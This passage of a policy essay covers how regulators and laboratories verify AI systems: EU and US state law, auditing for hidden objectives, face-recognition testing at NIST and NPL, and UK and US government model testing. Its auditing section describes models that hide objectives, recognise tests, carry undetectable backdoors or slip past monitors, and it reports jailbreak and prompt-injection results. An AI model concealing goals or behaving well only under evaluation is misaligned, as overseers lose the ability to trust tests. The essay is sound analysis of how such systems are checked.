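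The Commission also has to find people who can do the work. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Many experienced evaluators test models under voluntary agreements with the developers, so a strict reading would exclude some of the best candidates, while a lenient one would allow experts to examine recent clients. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about their independence.

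A single evaluation may also go out of date quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor fit for agents because they act over long periods and use outside tools. The paper concludes that occasional checks are not enough to oversee such systems. The regulation partly addresses this objection by letting the Commission define how a provider shares information in real time and for how long, though the Commission has not yet shown what it would do with that information.

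### Secrecy and security

Companies worry that access will expose their weights to thieves and their methods to competitors. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu point out that audit techniques can also be misused. If an examiner identifies the components that make a model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker who obtains that finding would know which components to disable.

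Under the regulation, outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The company's own employees already have the same access, so the added risk comes from a few more people and another organisation's computers. That risk is real, and the rule on logging may increase it, because access logs help a company notice when someone is copying its weights with a stolen account. As a compromise, the company could record who connected and how much data left its systems, but not what the examiners asked the model.

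The regulation could also let secrets leak from one company to another. Once a provider has received preliminary findings, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's unredacted file, which may include a competitor's documents. These advisers can't be the provider's employees or pass on what they read. If they take a job with the provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm.

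Seth and Sankarapu favour sealed computing environments, called secure enclaves, to keep examiners from copying the weights. They think this is feasible now for simpler analyses of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the extra computation is prohibitive for models with more than 405 billion. Examiners of the largest models will therefore probably have to use the company's own systems, where problems like Huawei's late hardware deliveries could delay their work.

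### Published promises in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives the state no comparable right to examine a model. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a further report when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

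Some alarming events may fall outside that duty. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might meet neither condition.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

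If a document is false, the state's main remedy is a lawsuit. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fines are much larger, at 3 per cent of revenue, which is $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's strictest duties begin.

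California needs a reason to suspect that something is wrong before it can sue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state is in a stronger position once an investigation begins, because the attorney general can subpoena documents, and a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document has to keep the full version for five years.

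Under SB 53, a false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This makes sense as a rule about honesty, but developers can be sincerely wrong about what their models will do. The law is therefore much better suited to checking a claim such as "we ran the tests in our framework" than a claim that a model is safe.

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The fullest case for this approach is in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report argues that governments that regulate quickly may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait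 may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the law.

The case for the value of disclosure is persuasive. A framework can commit a company to a test in advance, as a drug trial's protocol does, but only if it is detailed. A promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is so vague that a company can hardly break it. The company could be held to a promise to test each model for help with named kinds of attack, and to delay the release of any model that scores above a stated level. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

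Its account of verification is less convincing. Singer and his co-authors write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 doesn't let officials test a model that the company wants to keep closed. They acknowledge part of this gap when they urge California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, so the state and the companies draw on the same small pool of experts.

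The EU has broader powers but faces the same problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

### Can any access prove that something is absent?

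Even an examiner with every kind of access may be unable to verify some claims. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives (aims it pursues without revealing them) and won't escape human control. Companies mostly support such claims by testing how the model behaves. But a model that hides a property during tests produces the same results as a model without that property.

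Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would conceal it perfectly, clean results are equally likely with or without the objective, so the estimate stays at 10% no matter how many tests are run. If the model would instead reveal the objective with probability s in each independent test, n clean tests multiply the odds of a hidden objective by (1 − s)^n. When s is 1 in 1,000, 3,000 clean tests reduce the estimate from 10% to about 0.55%.

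The strict version of the argument therefore holds only if concealment is perfect, and nobody has shown that real models achieve this. Behavioural tests can provide evidence of absence if models slip up often enough, but the examiner doesn't know s, and the tests may not be independent. Some models can recognise tests, and such a model could behave well in all 3,000 but badly in use.

They accept that behavioural testing is adequate for measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. They also consider the objection that aviation regulators approve aircraft on the basis of tests and structured arguments, without proof that the aircraft have no faults. They reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how models fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. No comparable limits apply to what people may ask a general-purpose model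 to do.

White-box access helps because a model that conceals something in its output may still show traces of the concealment in its internal computation. Researchers can fit a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to score, for example, how likely an answer is to be deceptive. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If the probe caught 95% of deceptive answers from the examiner's model, one clean result would also reduce the 10% to about 0.6%, the same as 3,000 clean behavioural tests. This assumes the probe was used on an answer where the objective would have led the model to deceive.

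But researchers measured that catch rate on deception they had staged, so they knew which answers were deceptive. An examiner looking for an unknown objective has no known answers to check the probe against, and a probe that catches staged lies may miss other kinds. A company could also train its model until the probe found nothing wrong, without fixing the problem. Individual parts of a model are also hard to interpret. Models store more concepts than they have neurons (their basic computing units), so one neuron can take part in several unrelated concepts. Some of the more ambitious tools for separating these concepts have done worse than simple probes in practical tests.

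In the most direct test of white-box auditing, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. Seth and Sankarapu treat this as support for interpretability tools, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. It does support the EU's decision to ask for documents and model access together. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a regulator that found nothing would have to decide when to stop looking.

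*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a secret trigger that no practical black-box test will find. For one simple type of model, it also proves that a trigger can stay hidden even from someone with the full weights and training data. This second proof doesn't cover today's language models, and it concerns deliberate sabotage, not objectives that arise by accident. It still shows that full access to a model isn't guaranteed to reveal everything the model can do.

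Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a company would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence. The company would use a probe to detect the relevant signal, alter the components involved to see whether the behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after safety training. Agreement between the three methods would be harder to fake than a good score on one. An independent verifier would repeat all three analyses in a secure enclave, against pass marks set beforehand, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

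The pilot wouldn't settle the claims that worry them most. It accepts only claims that a verifier can decide with a set of test cases. Their example is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The pilot could show whether that refusal is robust, which is worth knowing. But the claim "This model has no hidden objective" doesn't qualify, because nobody has test cases with known answers for it.

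Their study also compares the access that 21 laws and other governance documents assume with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They find a gap in all seven of their main examples, including the EU's rules and SB 53. However, they judged evaluators' access by the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, and Regulation 2026/1755 has since given the Commission a legal way to obtain access to weights and internal computation. Their criticism still applies to California, although they wrongly suggest that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 53 kept civil penalties but dropped the earlier bill's requirement for outside audits.

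If their methods can't be made reliable, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask companies for narrower claims. A company might claim, for example, that a model can't get out of a particular test environment or send data past a particular monitor, whatever its objectives. Examiners can test such a claim directly by instructing the model to do what the company says it can't. The summer's break-ins show that companies can get these claims wrong too, but a break-in at least leaves evidence that someone outside the company can find.

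## Controlled tests of systems with one task

Some machine learning systems do a single task that has a right answer, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person or whether an essay was written by a human or a machine. A public laboratory can run such a system on examples whose answers it already knows and count the mistakes. Black-box access is enough for this, because the laboratory doesn't need to know how the model reaches its answers.

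### Face recognition at NIST

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and gives any two photographs a score for how alike the faces are. The user chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score is above it. If the threshold is low, the software reports false matches between different people, and if it is high, the software misses matches between two photographs of the same person.

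NIST, whose results the FTC used against IntelliVision, has tested facial recognition software for more than 20 years. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* explains that developers submit their algorithms voluntarily. NIST runs them on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen, and publishes the results under each developer's name. Algorithms use different scoring scales, so NIST sets each one's threshold to produce the same rate of false matches, which also prevents companies from improving their rankings by choosing a favorable threshold. It then compares how many true matches each algorithm misses.

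Everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake in these tests, which is seldom true of a chatbot's answers. Developers can't train on the test photographs, and NIST limits how often they can submit a system, so they can't find a winning version by trial and error.

In a study of demographic effects, NIST (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police, visa, immigration and border records. NIST needed so many because good software rarely matches photographs of two different people. A thousand people form about 500,000 pairs, but 10,000 form about 50 million, enough to measure an error that occurs once in a million comparisons. The study also had to measure the error rate separately for each combination of age, sex and origin.

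False-match rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Many algorithms had high false-match rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data was part of the cause.

The study also tested searches of a whole database, using 1.6 million FBI mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) notes that false matches were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, points to "undetectable" differences in the best software and questions whether the technology is inherently biased. NIST's results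 support the claim of undetectable differences for some algorithms, but a police force still has to check whether the software it bought uses one of them.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in NIST's tests, depending on conditions. Large differences between groups remain. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells such software, cites the Federation's figure for the top system in March 2025. That system's false-match rate was 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. These are the two extremes among many groups, so the typical gap is much smaller. The ratio also doesn't show the actual rates. If the lower rate were one in a million,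 the higher would be about one in 2,800.

A company with poor software can stay out of NIST's tests, and a company that takes part may submit a prototype that differs from the product it sells. A buyer can also ignore the results. British police were still using a 2020 version of their search software in 2025, although the manufacturer had updated it several times and NIST had recorded the improvement, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

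### How many tests are enough

After n independent tests without a failure, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 5% is about −3.

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The number rises to about 4,700 if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two. Even a system that fails once in 2,000 times, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 60,000. A developer with a good but imperfect system should therefore want a larger test that allows a few failures.

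An agency can expose a badly exaggerated claim with few test cases. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the underlying model caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages outside academic writing. Suppose an agency had tested it on 30 AI-written, non-academic passages. A tool that caught 98% would miss fewer than one on average, while Workado's would miss about 14. If the agency rejected the claim at five or more misses, it would wrongly reject a true claim about three times in 10,000 and wrongly accept Workado's about once in 10,000.

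The comparison is a little unfair to Workado, because the 98% referred to human and machine text together. The model's best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. Thirty mixed texts would still have been enough to test the claim. If the agency had rejected it at three or more errors, it would have had a 99% chance of exposing the false claim and about a 2% chance of rejecting a true one.

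Workado had taken the students' model from Hugging Face, CyberScoop reports. The FTC could therefore rely on the scores the students had already published. It approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

If the model had been secret, the FTC could have opened a customer account and run the 30 texts itself. Proving Workado's claim would have taken more texts, because showing that the error rate is below 2% requires about 150 without a mistake. Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude (FTC, 2025), so a tester would need about 150 texts for each program and each kind of writing.

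The texts also have to be independent. Thirty essays from one chatbot on one topic may all share the feature that the detector picks up, so testing all thirty can reveal little more than testing one. People who want to fool a detector alter the text first, so a test on unaltered text would reveal little about how well the detector catches theirs. According to CyberScoop, Workado itself offered a "pro version" that it said could make AI text undetectable.

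### The British police search

British police try to identify people in CCTV stills and phone footage by searching about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says in its *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The software, made by Cognitec, produces a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check.

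The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, describes the tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used 3,914 photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The database held another picture of the same person in 3,513 searches, but not in a further 3,914, so any match in those was false.

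With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also offers a candidate when the person isn't in the database at all. NPL therefore measured both kinds of result at five settings:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
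| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9% for photographs of Black women and 0.1% for those of white women. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported this as a difference of almost 100 times. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is very uncertain. NPL's standard error for white people is as large as the rate, which happens when a single person accounts for all the false matches. The ratio also changes with the threshold. At 0.70 it is only about five, although the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with about 10 at 0.80.

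At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, and the inequality was instead in how often it missed correct ones. It found the right person in 99% of searches for Asian men but only 83% of searches for Black men.

A false match may make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, white men made up 4% of the false top candidates when NPL gave each group equal weight, and 29% when it weighted the searches to match arrest figures. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the search photographs can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

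An earlier NPL test of different software, NEC's NeoFace, also showed how much the threshold matters. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST that NeoFace performed well, but wanted to see how it would perform in their own work, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). ID Tech reports that NPL found no significant difference between groups at the default threshold of 0.60, but a significant one at 0.58 and below. Calling such software "unbiased" therefore means little without giving the threshold. Thresholds aren't comparable between products, so 0.60 on NeoFace may be stricter or looser than 0.80 on Cognitec's software.

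### What the police did with the result

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. Wilding and Boffey report that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

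The forces' concern was reasonable, since a missed match can leave a serious crime unsolved. But judging by the laboratory tests, a higher threshold shouldn't remove so many correct matches. Even at 0.90, the software found the right person in 92% of searches. If nearly all the possible matches had been correct, the share of searches that returned one should have fallen from 56% to about 52%. Either most of the lost results were false, or correct matches score much lower on real CCTV images than on NPL's good photographs. The NPCC could have found out which by checking how many of a sample of the lost results had led to the right person.

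The Home Office and the NPCC wouldn't tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary puts the chance of finding the right person "at the operational setting" at over 99%. In NPL's table, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are common for Black women. The summary says only that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups in "a limited set of circumstances".

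The public and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned much later. NPL's report came out on 4 December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the next day, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". NIST routinely publishes its results, but the Home Office, which was responsible for the software, had paid for this test and decided when to release the results.

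The ICO has since published a wider report on police face recognition. Its audits found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. In November 2026, the Home Office announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

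### A perfect score

The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a perfect score on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches and gave no false match in the other 3,914.

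If the 3,914 searches without a false match were independent, the 3/n rule would put the false-match rate below about 0.08%. But the photographs show only 401 people, about ten pictures each, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture probably does so in others. NPL's standard error at a lower threshold is about 1.7 times what independent searches would give. On that basis, the 3,914 searches are equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to about 0.2%. For Black women, of whom there were only 60, the same calculation gives a limit of about 2%.

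NPL identified the perfect range after seeing the scores, so confirming the range would require new photographs. Outside it, differences between groups return. At a threshold that gave false matches in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by ethnicity and sex narrowly missed statistical significance, possibly because NPL's test included too few people.

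The police database is also about 100 times larger than NPL's, and every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. If those chances were equal and independent, a false-match rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in a search of 19 million photographs. Some algorithms adjust their scores for the size of the database, so the real increase could be much smaller. NPL reports each rate together with the database size for this reason, but the Home Office's summary doesn't mention the difference.

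### From the laboratory to the street

NPL's volunteers mostly faced the camera, and in the cropped pictures their eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Real searches often start from worse images. The police inspectorate found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). NPL warned that police might have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

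The Home Office relies on human checks to catch false matches, but NPL's test didn't cover those checks. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. The Federation of American Scientists says a person who looks at the same two pictures may still be unable to correct the software, because it is often better than people at comparing faces and its mistakes tend to occur on difficult pairs.

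Evidence from outside the photographs is a better check, but only if officers use it. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day. The police had his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

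How often a match is wrong also depends on the share of people in the search photographs who are in the database, which no laboratory can measure. If half the women in 1,000 searches for Black women were in the database, the police would get about 497 correct matches and 50 false ones at NPL's error rates for Cognitec's software at 0.80. If only a tenth were, they would get about 99 correct matches and 89 false ones, so nearly half the matches would point to the wrong person.

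British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures cited in CaraComp's article. Forces could work out how many of those matches were correct by recording the outcome of each one, but the inspectors found that police don't always log their searches.

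## Government laboratories that test general-purpose models

Unlike face recognition software, a general-purpose model can both draft a contract and look for security holes in a company's network, and nobody has a list of everything else it might do. The British and American governments began setting up laboratories to test such models in late 2023. Both laboratories concentrate on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and on how well a model's safeguards work. Neither can legally force a company to hand over a model.

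### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

A general-purpose model has no fixed task, so a laboratory has to choose a few tasks to represent all the others, and a different choice can reverse the result. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gives an example in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, so a laboratory that ran only this test would have reported strong safeguards. But the model never refused when CAISI asked it, without an openly malicious purpose, to build working attacks on ten known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

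Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the test. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics problems were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, even though the prompt only tells the model how to lay out its answer. For longer tasks, the tester limits how much text the model can process and supplies scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other laboratories on one well-known programming test, and it thinks the likely reason is that the laboratories use different prompts, scaffolding and limits. A model may therefore fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon.

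Companies also release new versions quickly. OpenAI released at least three successors to GPT-5 in the nine months after it came out in August 2025, and a test result for one version is only a rough guide to the next. Models are increasingly able to recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a laboratory weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### How the UK AI Security Institute works

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the science ministry, not a regulator, and it doesn't certify models as safe. Leading developers let it test new models before release, under voluntary agreements. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

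Early access gives the company time to fix what the institute finds. It can also give testers a version of the model that no customer gets, without the filters around it. CAISI used such versions to compare the abilities of American models with those of GLM-5.2, then switched the filters back on to test the safeguards.

In May 2024 the institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that presents each task to the model and manages any tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result, for example by comparing it with a known answer or having another model grade it. Because the parts are separate, a second laboratory can run the same tasks with a different solver and see how much the score changes. Inspect also logs the exchanges with the model, so a reviewer can check whether the model or a broken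 tool caused a failure.

Several other national institutes use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and CAISI used it for some of its tests of GLM-5.2. Using the same tool makes results easier to compare, but a weakness in one of Inspect's standard solvers could cause several governments to underestimate a model in the same way.

The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. The institute publishes some findings itself, and others appear in the documents that companies issue with new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none from CAISI. Those lists are evidence that the institute finds real faults, but the companies write the documents, so readers can't tell what else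 the institute reported.

### An attack on a simulated network

In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws.

The institute used two kinds of test. One was the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to exploit a flaw in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

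The second kind of test was closer to a real attack. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would take 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

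Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do it, but give only a rough estimate of how often. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no human defenders or defensive software and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

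Mythos Preview failed in another simulation, this one of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test provided almost no evidence about how well it can attack industrial equipment.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The American laboratory is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

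In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first results that September. The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some of the benchmarks were public, and the centre built others privately with universities and other agencies.

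The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material it was working on, such as an email. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did.

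*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the centre ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers instead of using the company's online service. This is the right test for a business that downloads the weights. One technical criticism is that it may not be the right test for someone who uses DeepSeek's app, because the company can add filters to its service, just as American companies can. In the GLM-5.2 report, the centre itself warns that tests through a developer's own service may give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

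The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more is weaker because it rests on one American model, which cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out that the centre had paired DeepSeek's model with a smaller American one. That comparison is reasonable if the two perform equally well, but it can't support a general statement about Chinese and American prices. The figure of "12 times" is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%.

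CAISI also counted how often models repeated Beijing's narratives, but not how often they repeated Washington's. Chinese law gives testers a good reason to look for Beijing's narratives, but a test that can find only one country's propaganda can't rank models by overall bias. CAISI later expanded its set of questions before testing Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, so that model's scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

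Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report proved that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified versions of open models, replied in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the government had presented the ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a foreign threat. Hartford is right about the tone of the announcement, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to result from the choice of a few questions.

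### DeepSeek's scores and the centre's

The centre's next major DeepSeek evaluation, in spring 2026, is a better example of validation, because it checked a specific claim. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its new model, V4 Pro, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. These are some of the scores:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
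|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing software (public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (secret) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The centre combined such scores using a method from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The centre then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It rescales ability so that every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

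The centre repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result. The two sides' findings differ mainly because they used different tests, so the difference doesn't mean that DeepSeek misreported anything. The centre says it chose its tests before it saw any results, as researchers do in drug trials.

V4 did much worse on the secret software test than on the public one, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by almost the same amount. The drop is therefore weak evidence that V4 had seen the public test during training. The public test may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. No one outside the laboratory, including DeepSeek, can check the secret test for mistakes.

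The eight-month figure is also an average over five equally weighted fields. In mathematics and science, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6, so a user who needs only those would hardly notice a lag. The centre also found that the Chinese model was cheaper than the American model closest to it in ability on five of seven benchmarks, and it published that result even though it contradicted the previous year's message.

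### Publication and independence

The centre had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since been the centre's acting head.

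In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order lets companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 30 days before release. It also creates a second, secret testing process. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and that the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release.

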